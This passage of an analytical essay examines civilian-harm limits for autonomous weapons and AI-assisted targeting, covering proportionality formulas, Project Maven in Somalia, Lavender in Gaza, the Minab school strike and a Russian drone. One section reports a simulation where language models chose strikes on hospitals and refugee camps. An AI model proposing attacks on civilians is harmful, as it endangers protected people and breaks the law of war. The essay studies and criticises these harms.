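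Limiting the expected civilian deaths for each target does not cap the total. If a hundred weapons each find a tank and each attack is expected to kill 0.9 civilians, every attack falls within a limit of one, but the whole operation is expected to kill 90. The Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I, which Zając quotes, says that a coordinated attack in many places "can only be judged in its entirety". The commander would therefore also need an overall limit, and the weapons would need some way to keep a shared count of expected deaths.

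### When eight of ten vehicles leave

A preset limit on civilian deaths can become wrong if the number of enemy targets in the area changes after the weapon is activated. In an invented example, ten armoured vehicles have stopped in a village on their way to attack a friendly position. The commander judges that destroying the column would justify up to five civilian deaths, and launches an autonomous weapon with a blast large enough to cover it. The weapon's software estimates three deaths in the neighbouring houses, which is within the limit. Before the weapon arrives, eight of the vehicles drive off.

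An attack on the remaining two would still kill three people in the houses. If the acceptable harm falls in step with the number of vehicles, at half a death per vehicle, the limit should now be one. What the weapon does depends on how the commander expressed the limit:

| Limit loaded before launch | Ten vehicles, 3 deaths expected | Two vehicles, 3 deaths expected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 deaths for the column | Attacks | Attacks |
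| 0.5 deaths per vehicle found | Attacks (limit 5) | Holds fire (limit 1) |
| 1 death, whatever it finds | Holds fire | Holds fire |

The fixed limit of five permits an attack that the commander would now consider excessive. The fixed limit of one prevents that attack, but would also have prevented the attack on all ten vehicles, which the commander thought justified. Counting the vehicles gives the result he wanted in both cases, but only because the example assumes that each vehicle is worth the same. If the advantage lay in stopping the column's attack on the friendly position, two vehicles that could not carry out that attack alone may be worth much less than a fifth of the column. If the two are the command vehicle and the column's air defence, they may be worth more than a fifth.

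Counting vehicles also makes the limit depend on labelling them correctly, because one error can both raise the limit and leave civilians out of the estimate. Suppose four lorries carrying displaced families pull up beside the two remaining vehicles, and the weapon labels the lorries military. It counts six military vehicles and raises its limit from one death to three. Its estimate leaves out the families and stays at three, so it attacks. If each lorry holds two people and all of them die along with the three civilians already in the estimate, the attack kills eleven civilians when the limit should have been one.

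The commander could have foreseen some of this. If such columns stop for 20 to 60 minutes, with every duration equally likely, the chance that the column has begun to leave is 25 percent after half an hour and 75 percent after 50 minutes. A limit for ten vehicles therefore makes sense only if the weapon arrives soon or can detect whether the vehicles are still there.

### Advantage that no sensor can read

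The broader objection is that military advantage depends on facts no sensor can detect. A tank on the road the attacker plans to use for tomorrow's offensive matters more than an identical tank elsewhere. In Schmitt and Thurnher's example, an attack on a command post that would kill five civilians yields more advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. Human Rights Watch concluded from such difficulties that nobody could program a robot to reproduce the human judgement involved.

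Schmitt replies that the law expects people and machines to be reasonable, not perfect, and leaves commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement. That is a good defence of an officer who sets a sensible limit for circumstances he understands, but a weaker one of applying the same limit after the circumstances have changed, because nobody has judged the new ones.

Zając adds that a weapon without information about the current situation would usually be too cautious, because it would count only the general value of destroying a tank and ignore any special value the tank had that day. Zając acknowledges that a tank is sometimes worth less than usual, because its crew has abandoned it or the enemy is about to surrender. If three in ten tanks in a sector are useless wrecks that the weapon cannot recognise, attacking a tank there yields on average only 70 percent of the usual advantage, so a limit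 of one expected civilian death should fall to about 0.7. Zając compares a weapon that has no information about a surrender to a soldier who has not heard about it, but a soldier on the spot might see a white flag or the crew walking away.

A better reply is to confine the weapon to settings where the military advantage hardly varies or where there are no civilians to harm. Zając would allow attacks in deserts, polar regions and restricted military zones, and expects few problems with most targets at sea and almost all targets in the air. His view of air targets is too optimistic, because falling debris injured people in the Emirates.

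Missile defence still suits Zając's division of the work better than hunting tanks does. Stopping a missile that is about to hit a ship is worthwhile on almost any day of the war. If eight of ten missiles turn away, the other two are just as dangerous, so the problem with the column does not arise. Radar data can even indicate part of the advantage of shooting a missile down, since one heading for empty water may not be worth intercepting. The captain can judge in advance how much risk from debris is acceptable, and software can estimate where the debris would fall. None of this helps if the contact is an airliner, because the software's estimate would not include the passengers.

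### Attempts to program the test

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, turn the proportionality test into a formula. An attack passes if

expected civilian harm / expected military advantage ≤ p

where p is the highest acceptable ratio. Human annotators would score many possible outcomes for military advantage, civilian lives and other values, and a machine-learning model would learn to predict the scores of new outcomes. The system would weight these by how likely each outcome was. Explicit rules would then apply the legal tests, so that a person could see which test an attack had failed.

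The formula does not help with choosing p, which is still the hardest decision. It also assumes that twice the advantage always justifies twice the harm, which is not a legal rule. To minimise harm, Kwik and colleagues would pick the option with the lowest ratio of expected harm to advantage. An attack with one expected death and an advantage score of 2 has a ratio of 0.5. One with four expected deaths and a score of 10 has a ratio of 0.4, so the rule selects it, even if the smaller attack would have achieved all the commander needed. Kwik and colleagues have not built or tested their design, and they say that some parts, such as distinguishing combatants from civilians, may still be very difficult.

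*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates a person and an AI system assessing proportionality together. In the scenario, planners have an hour to decide whether to launch a cyberattack that would disable air defences in a coastal city but might also cut hospital data links. Equations track the person's expertise and workload, the AI's competence, the trust between them and how much authority the AI has. The proportionality score was positive for only 44 percent of the hour, a result that in the model meant delaying, replanning or abandoning the attack.

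The 44 percent figure is weak evidence about real operations because Maathuis and Cools chose the model's starting values. The model also makes military advantage depend partly on the AI's authority. When trust collapsed and the AI lost authority, the calculated advantage fell below zero, even though disabling the air defences would have been just as useful. The result therefore shows more about how the equations behave than about whether people and software can judge proportionality together.

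### Language models choosing targets

Militaries are also trying out language models as decision-support systems that propose plans and targets to a commander. Drinkall tested how GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 choose targets in a simulated air conflict. In each run, one model played all six fictional countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose three actions per turn from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Drinkall ran each model 30 times, ten in each of three regional settings.

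The analysis covers ten of the 30 actions. Five were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five were on "dual-use" targets, such as a railway station or a port, which may be lawful to strike if they serve a military purpose.

| Model | Civilian strikes per run (95% interval) | Runs with at least one | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 67% | 17.43 |
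| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | About a third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 17% | 14.77 |

LLaMA-3.1 was clearly more likely than either of the other two models to strike a civilian target at least once in a run. The number of civilian strikes differed statistically significantly only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, and the models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes. Six countries each have three actions in each of 14 turns, which gives up to 252 choices per run, so even LLaMA-3.1's civilian strikes would be only about 1.4 percent of the choices in a full run.

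But the strikes were spread unevenly across runs. Gemini-2.5's average implies 27 civilian strikes, all in five of its 30 runs, or more than five in each. LLaMA-3.1 made about 104 in 20 runs, also about five in each. The models therefore seem to differ mainly in how often a run includes civilian strikes, and much less in how many it includes. An officer who tried one of them a few times and saw no unlawful proposals could easily have missed the problem.

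Drinkall also gave strikes on each kind of civilian or dual-use target a notional death toll, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. Each figure is the average death toll of three historical attacks. The mean toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, because the models moved towards deadlier kinds of target. Drinkall warns that these values are useful only for comparing models, since they ignore the time of day, population density and any warning to civilians.

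The rates apply to three general-purpose models that their makers have since superseded, and militaries may use versions adapted for their own purposes. No human officer reviewed the choices. The benchmark also did not test how the models weigh civilian harm against military advantage, the comparison that proportionality requires, because it assigned no civilian deaths to strikes on military targets and no military advantage score to any target. To test this, researchers would have to offer the models military targets of differing value with differing numbers of civilians nearby, and compare their choices with those of experienced targeting officers.

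## What AI-assisted targeting has meant for civilians

Armed forces already use software to propose targets. A person approves each attack, so the software is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover it, because the United Nations definition requires one system to both select and strike a target, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). But an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds has handed the software much more of the decision than one who studies it for a day.

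### Somalia before and after Maven

The Pentagon's Project Maven uses computer vision to find people and vehicles in drone footage. Katrina Manson, a journalist who published a book on the programme in 2026, reports that it reached American special forces in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) divides the records of Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, into the two years before that date and the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, and the last row of this table is calculated from them.

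| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

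Maven could have contributed to both, since its purpose is to find more targets faster. But President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes nine months before it arrived. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, American forces under Obama could usually target suspected members of the armed group Al Shabab only if they threatened the United States. A March 2017 directive let US Africa Command kill anyone it judged to be a member. The Trump administration also relaxed the earlier requirement of near certainty that a strike would harm no civilians, and it let lower-ranking officers approve strikes.

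Shabibi's comparison cannot separate the software's effect from that of these changes. The earlier period includes about 15 months under the old rules and nine under the new ones, while the later period comes entirely after the change. Strikes were also increasing before Maven could have had much effect. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in an article on Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* page, counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than three times the previous year's number. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year.

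Later strike numbers also changed more with the president than with the technology. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Somalia in Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term, 51 under Biden, and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Strikes fell by more than three-quarters under Biden, even though the Pentagon kept expanding Maven.

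The higher rate of civilian harm per strike would be more worrying evidence against the software, but it may be due to chance. The rounded rates imply that about nine of the 64 earlier strikes and about 31 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians. If the true rate had not changed, a difference at least that large would appear about one time in four.

The records also have problems. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the later period may combine two organisations' methods. That page also gave a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007, but Shabibi's two periods alone total 104. Either Airwars has since added cases, or the new analysis includes strikes harder to attribute to the United States.

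Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and says that the role of AI is "nigh impossible" to establish because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Readers who saw only the title of the version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), could miss this. Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is sound. A better test would divide the earlier period at March 2017 and compare Somalia with a country where the rules loosened but the software was not yet in use.

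A Pentagon inquiry into a 2018 strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child found that the forces involved had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023). If so, the procedures allowed the mistake whether or not Maven played any part, and even a full account of the software might not explain the deaths.

Little is publicly known about how much judgement officers in Somalia handed over, but Shabibi describes one attack in Syria in more detail. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were driving home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results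 of a second review.

If Barakat is right, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the mistake was deciding that the people inside were enemies. That decision was still the commander's, but he had to make it during a raid, about a vehicle his own observers had not been following.

### Lavender and the limit of 20

In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly used software to propose individuals to kill. Yuval Abraham described the system, Lavender, in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected fighters.

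The officers said that, about two weeks into the war, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90 percent were correct, and approved wide use of the list. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man, because the armed groups have few if any women in their ranks. This check would catch a woman on the list, but not a man who shared a fighter's name or used a fighter's old phone, and Abraham's sources described both errors. At that rate, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. On this account, officers left nearly all the judgement about who was a fighter to the system.

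The sources also said that commanders permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter in the first weeks of the war, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The army often attacked junior fighters at home, where their families were. Software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left, so a house of ten counted as five if half the neighbourhood had left.

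That is a poor estimate for a particular house, though it may be a fair average for a street. If half the families have left, each house holds either ten people or none. When the target has just come home, his family has probably stayed, so the true figure is likely nearer ten.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify fighters or predict who might be one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. It also denied carrying out strikes when it expected excessive civilian harm. Both accounts include software that combined information about people and analysts who had to approve targets, but they differ on whether the analysts did any real checking.

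Later reporting supports what Abraham's sources said about permitted civilian deaths. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the first day of the war, let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike on a wide range of targets, including ordinary fighters. The report drew on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after that day's attacks but maintained that the new rules were lawful. Lavender's 10 percent error rate still depends on Abraham's sources, and no independent test of the system is public. It is also unclear how many strikes began with Lavender's list.

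According to these accounts, commanders set the limit of 20 about two weeks before they approved wide use of Lavender. They could have used the same list with a limit of one, or applied the limit of 20 to a short list analysts had compiled by hand. As a matter of policy, commanders chose both the limit and the score above which Lavender marked someone as a suspected fighter.

The software let officers apply that policy far more often. A limit of 20 civilian deaths per target permits at most 2,000 deaths if the targets are 100 fighters, but 740,000, about a third of Gaza's population, if they are the 37,000 people on the list. The larger figure is a ceiling, not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and an attack could kill fewer people than the limit allowed.

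### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times reported that UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the city's prosecutor later gave a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Bloomberg puts the number of children at 123.

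The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) and had once been inside its perimeter. Most public information about the error comes from Bloomberg's interviews with officials familiar with an unpublished Pentagon investigation. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* and Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* summarise those interviews. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of the account than for others.

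| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Walls separated the school from the base by about 2017 | Commercial satellite images |
| The United States fired the missiles | Tomahawk fragments, and officials' accounts |
| The main targeting database still listed the site as an IRGC facility | Unnamed officials |
| Some staff expected Maven to notice outdated intelligence | Unnamed officials |
| Maven malfunctioned or chose the school on its own | No public evidence |

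In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the entry. The school had its own website, but The New York Times found that targeting staff had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is puzzling because commercial images from 2018 showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. The military's images may have been slightly older than reported, or whoever examined them may have missed the signs.

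By 2026 Maven had grown from a video-analysis tool into the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff prepare targets. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, relied too heavily on the system. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. Former military officials who spoke to Semafor also blamed the people who had maintained the outdated data.

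Palantir's defence may be correct, but it also suggests how the error got through. If staff left the checking to Maven, and Palantir did not consider that its job, nobody may have checked the data. This is an unusual kind of automation bias, because the staff seem to have trusted the software to do something it was not designed to do.

The Pentagon does not appear to have released its findings on the strike. In July CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review of it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Sources told Bloomberg that by mid-October the main investigation had been nearly complete for months, and that officials planned to hold the report until after the November elections, in a story The Straits Times ran as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon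 said the investigation was still under way.

In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding is not binding, and the White House dismissed it. In Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, raises the central question for an investigation, which is whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system that processed it. If an analyst could have found the school's website with a simple search, it is hard to see why that check was not feasible for a target planned before the war began.

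### More targets, less checking for each

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, about one every 86 seconds. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that staff had needed hours to prepare target lists in earlier conflicts. Before the attack, Maven helped them do much of that work in minutes. Officials said the order for an overwhelming opening assault also left less time for final checks.

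The pace can increase errors in two ways. More targets give more chances for a mistake, and each target gets less checking unless the number of checkers rises too. If N is the number of proposed targets, s the share that are wrong, and m the share of wrong targets that reviewers miss, then on average

wrong targets struck = N × s × m

In a hypothetical example, reviewers have 1,000 working hours a day, and 2 percent of proposed targets are wrong. With 50 targets a day, they can spend 20 hours on each and miss one wrong target in ten, so the force strikes 50 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.1 wrong targets a day, or one every ten days. With 1,000 targets a day, they have one hour for each and miss half the wrong ones, so the force strikes 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 wrong targets a day, which is a hundred times as many from only twenty times as many proposed targets.

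Better software could offset this by proposing a smaller share of wrong targets. In the example, that share would have to fall from 2 percent to 0.4 percent to keep the risk per strike unchanged, and to 0.02 percent to keep the total number of wrong strikes from rising.

Checking at Minab had also become less thorough because fewer people were left to do it. Military Times, citing Politico, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 percent and Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that no one on the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm had reviewed the Minab site.

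Outdated data does the most harm where military and civilian sites are next to each other. If a remote depot closes but stays in the database, a missile aimed at it will probably hit an empty building. But when an army gives up part of a base in a town, civilians may move into the buildings. A reviewer who sees military activity next door also has little reason to doubt the old military label. If staff mistake a school for part of the base, the usual estimate of civilian harm leaves out the children inside.

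A person's formal approval does little to correct this if they see only the same outdated entry. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The case that such tools protect civilians

Supporters of these systems argue that better information lets a force find its enemies and avoid everyone else. A Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny. Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. The argument about better information is plausible, because an analyst who can see drone video, intercepted signals and a list of protected sites on one screen should make fewer mistakes than one who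 has to search several systems. The Pentagon's chief AI officer says staff had to search eight or nine before Maven.

Most of the evidence officials offer, however, concerns speed. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, said at Vanderbilt University that its system could handle more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. A 2024 study from Georgetown University reported that an American army corps using Maven could match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people. This saves a lot of labour, but it does not show that the targets were more often correct, and it leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake.

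The available accuracy figures for these systems are low. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting system was about 25 percent accurate in real conditions, while its stated confidence was 90 percent. These systems have probably improved since. The figures also compare software with people, whereas the armed forces propose to use both together. But accurate object recognition would not have saved the school, because the building was where the database placed it and only its use had changed.

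Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works better against targets in the open, which would include most fixed bases in Iran. To protect civilians, his company still requires an operator to order each strike.

To show that the tools improve precision, the Pentagon could compare civilian casualties in strikes that used them with casualties in similar strikes that did not. The comparison would have to allow for the rules in force, which seem to matter a great deal. Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism reviewed 884 air operations in four countries and linked the civilian toll to who could authorise strikes and how much harm commanders could accept, according to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq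 and Somalia*. The Pentagon has the records for such a study but keeps secret which strikes used AI.

Software may help civilians most by checking targets already on the list. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the new functions had already found some anomalies. Software can repeat this check on thousands of old entries overnight, which no staff could do by hand. At Minab, the check might have caught the error if the software had access to recent images or to the separate system where the analyst recorded the changes in 2019.

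## Limiting the area, the time and the kind of target

A commander who launches a weapon that chooses its own target can still decide where it may search, for how long and what it may attack. The commander defines what it may attack with a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as a target, such as the shape and heat of a tank or the speed and height of a missile. A preset limit on civilian deaths can stop an attack on a real target with civilians nearby, but it does not help if the weapon mistakes the civilians for the target, so the limits on area, time and profile have to guard against that mistake.

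Armies already control people in a similar way. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, start from "mission command", in which a commander states the aim, sets constraints and a threshold for risk, and leaves local decisions to subordinates. They think this suits increasingly autonomous machines better than "meaningful human control", a popular phrase they associate with micromanagement. But a lieutenant ordered to destroy a column of lorries can see that the lorries are full of families and hold fire, even if the orders didn't cover that case. A weapon will hold fire only if its designers or commander provided for it, so its limits need to be tighter than a lieutenant's orders.

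### Counting the lookalikes

Suppose a weapon is searching for military lorries in an area that farm lorries also use. Some farm lorries are there when the commander activates it, and others arrive while it searches. The expected number of false matches is

(d × A + r × t) × p

where d is the number of farm lorries per square kilometre at the start, A is the area, r is the number arriving per hour, t is the length of the window in hours, and p is the chance that the weapon takes any one of them for a target.

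In an invented example, a weapon searches an area of 5 square kilometres for two hours. At 0.2 farm lorries per square kilometre, the area contains an average of one lorry at the start. At 0.5 arrivals an hour, an average of one more arrives during the search. If the weapon wrongly matches 10 percent of these lorries, the commander should expect 0.2 false matches per launch, or one for every five launches. The table shows the effect of other limits, with the same arrival rate and the same 10 percent.

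| Area | Window | Present at start | Arriving | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sq km | 2 hours | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 sq km | 2 hours | 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 5 sq km | 12 minutes | 1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 2.5 sq km | 12 minutes | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 5 sq km | 24 hours | 1 | 12 | 1.3 |

Halving the area and cutting the window to 12 minutes together remove 70 percent of the risk. The traffic determines which limit matters more. In the day-long search, nearly all the farm lorries arrive after activation, so halving the area would reduce the expected number of false matches only from 1.3 to 1.25.

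The limits also reduce the weapon's military usefulness. If the enemy lorry is equally likely to be anywhere in the 5 square kilometres, halving the area halves the chance of finding it. Shortening the window may reduce that chance much less. If the weapon can search the whole area in 12 minutes, it has probably found a parked lorry by then, and the rest of the two hours mainly gives civilians time to arrive. But if the enemy is still on the way, a short window may close before they arrive.

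The model assumes that the weapon has only one chance to misjudge each lorry. A weapon that circled and looked at the same lorry five times, with independent errors, would wrongly match it at least once 41 percent of the time. The model also assumes that lorries travel separately. An average of 0.2 could mean one wrong lorry every five launches or a convoy of ten every fifty, and a commander might accept the first but not the second. The model leaves out civilians standing near a correctly identified target, weapons that stray outside the area, enemies who disguise their vehicles, and the number of warheads. A weapon with only one warhead can make at most one mistaken attack, which is a reason to limit the number of engagements as well.

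The false-match rate, p, is usually the least certain figure. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was far less accurate than its stated confidence, which suggests how wrong a stated figure can be. Tight limits cannot make up for poor testing. If the true rate were 40 percent instead of 10, the tighter limits would give 0.24 expected false matches, more than the looser limits gave in the original example.

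### How fast the judgement goes stale

Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues* (October 2025, revised December 2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross argues that the attack begins when someone activates the weapon, which is the last point at which a person necessarily makes a decision. It compares this with the rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine.

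On the Red Cross's reading, the commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time in the window. That includes allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. This reading seems better than one in which the attack begins only when the weapon selects a target, because the duties to verify the target and weigh the harm would then arise when nobody was there to perform them.

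The assessment can go out of date quickly. Suppose a reconnaissance drone shows no civilian lorries in the area, and lorries arrive at random at the same rate of 0.5 an hour. The chance that none has arrived is 90 percent 12 minutes after the drone takes the picture, 61 percent after an hour and 37 percent after two hours. If the picture is 40 minutes old at launch and the flight takes 20 minutes, the assessment is already an hour old when the weapon starts searching, and limiting the search to 12 minutes does nothing to shorten that hour.

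Arrivals are rarely that regular either. If a market opens at eight, a survey at ten to eight is a poor guide to how many people will be there in the next hour, and a commander who knows the market hours should plan for the crowd.

How long a judgement stays valid also depends on the kind of target. The Red Cross distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, from those that are military only because of their location, purpose or current use. A lorry that carries soldiers in the morning may carry fleeing families in the afternoon, and the weapon's sensors may detect no difference. A person's status can change within seconds, so a time limit short enough for tanks could still be far too long for soldiers. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected at once, and the Red Cross doubts that a general target profile could cover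 all the ways in which this happens.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. It hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. In a New York Times investigation published in August, Ukrainian officers and drone specialists concluded that people had sent the drone towards the station but software had chosen its exact target, probably the propane tanks.

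Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists most of the evidence, and *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, adds some of the evidence's limits. Some findings establish more than others.

| Finding | What follows from it |
|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals | Nobody was steering them by radio, but a drone on a preset route needs no antenna either |
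| The group of about six drones sent no radio signals | The same |
| Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, and Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs | The drones could run image-recognition software |
| One computer held pictures of the terrain | The drone could find its way without satellite navigation |
| Its code showed which kinds of object the system was trained to recognise and attack | The system was built to select objects, if the Ukrainian specialists read the code correctly |
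| The fatal drone was aiming at the propane tanks | An inference, since it hit a wall |

It is also unclear which drone the code came from. Reporters photographed computers in the wreckage of two drones that had failed to explode, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. According to officials cited by Meduza, the readable computer was in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the computers were in the wreckage of other Russian drones. If The Insider is right, the case against the fatal drone rests on the plausible assumption that it was the same as the others, not on direct evidence.

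Outlook India (2026) notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed using autonomous targeting, and the specialists who read the code work for a country at war with Russia. According to Rzeczpospolita, Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings held, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The Insider leaves out this condition, as does the headline of Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). On this evidence, Russia was probably testing drones that choose their own final target, but it is less certain that this drone had done so.

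If the account is right, these people died because the drone failed to fly round a building, not because the software mistook them for propane tanks. Their deaths would not count as a false match in the lookalike model or in a test of object recognition alone. A Ukrainian specialist told the Times that developers had trained the system in virtual reality, which may have prepared it poorly for real streets, though no one has established that this caused the crash.

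The limits on area and target were also narrow, since the drone had to search one petrol station for a particular kind of object. These limits protected nobody because people had chosen a petrol station in a city. A petrol station is normally civilian, although it can become a lawful target if, for example, it fuels army vehicles. Neither Meduza nor Rzeczpospolita mentions any such use. Unless the station was used in such a way, the attack was already unlawful before the software selected a target.

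Residents have since put up nets over hundreds of kilometres of road and set plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software. If the sheets work, armies can use similar tricks to hide their own equipment. A profile's false-match rate may then change during a war as people learn what the weapon looks for, and a commander who relies on earlier tests may not notice.

### Jammed links as a claim of necessity

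The military argument for drones that can finish an attack alone is that they would still be useful when jamming cuts the radio link to the operator. Unlike a ship's crew facing a saturation attack, who have too little time to decide, the operator may have plenty of time but cannot see the target or steer the drone.

A drone can resist jamming without choosing its own target. Outlook India reports that with the interceptors Ukraine's defence ministry announced in June, the operator selects an incoming drone and orders the attack, and the interceptor then guides itself. Meduza reports that until now both armies have used machine vision on a large scale only for this last stage, after a person has picked the target.

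Suppose jamming begins 2 kilometres from the target and the drone flies at 30 metres per second. If the operator marks the target just before the link fails, the drone flies alone for about 67 seconds, so the operator's judgement is about a minute old at impact. Letting software choose the target helps only if the operator cannot identify it in time, perhaps because the camera is too poor at that distance, the target has moved or the enemy is jamming the whole route. Those conditions are realistic, especially for vehicles far behind the front.

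They do not fit the propane tanks at a petrol station, which do not move and which someone could have marked on a photograph before launch. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming cannot break that link, although the cable limits the drones' range and can snag.

The legal test is similar. The Red Cross argues that attackers cannot excuse failing to take a precaution because their chosen weapon made it impossible. If another feasible weapon would have let a person stop the attack and spare civilians, the rules may require the attacker to use it. Jamming therefore supports a claim of necessity only if it also rules out such weapons.

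Rzeczpospolita summarises supporters' argument that an autonomous drone can examine the scene just before it strikes, while an artillery crew cannot change its mind after firing. This is a fair point where the alternative is shelling the same area. But a drone that searches for its target may attack somewhere the commander never considered, while a shell usually lands near where its crew aimed.

### Ukraine's own tests

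Ukraine is testing similar weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, told the Times that in recent months Ukrainian forces had tried systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Rzeczpospolita and Digital Trends both report that the targets were fuel stores and military equipment, and that Fedorov said the tests had killed no civilians.

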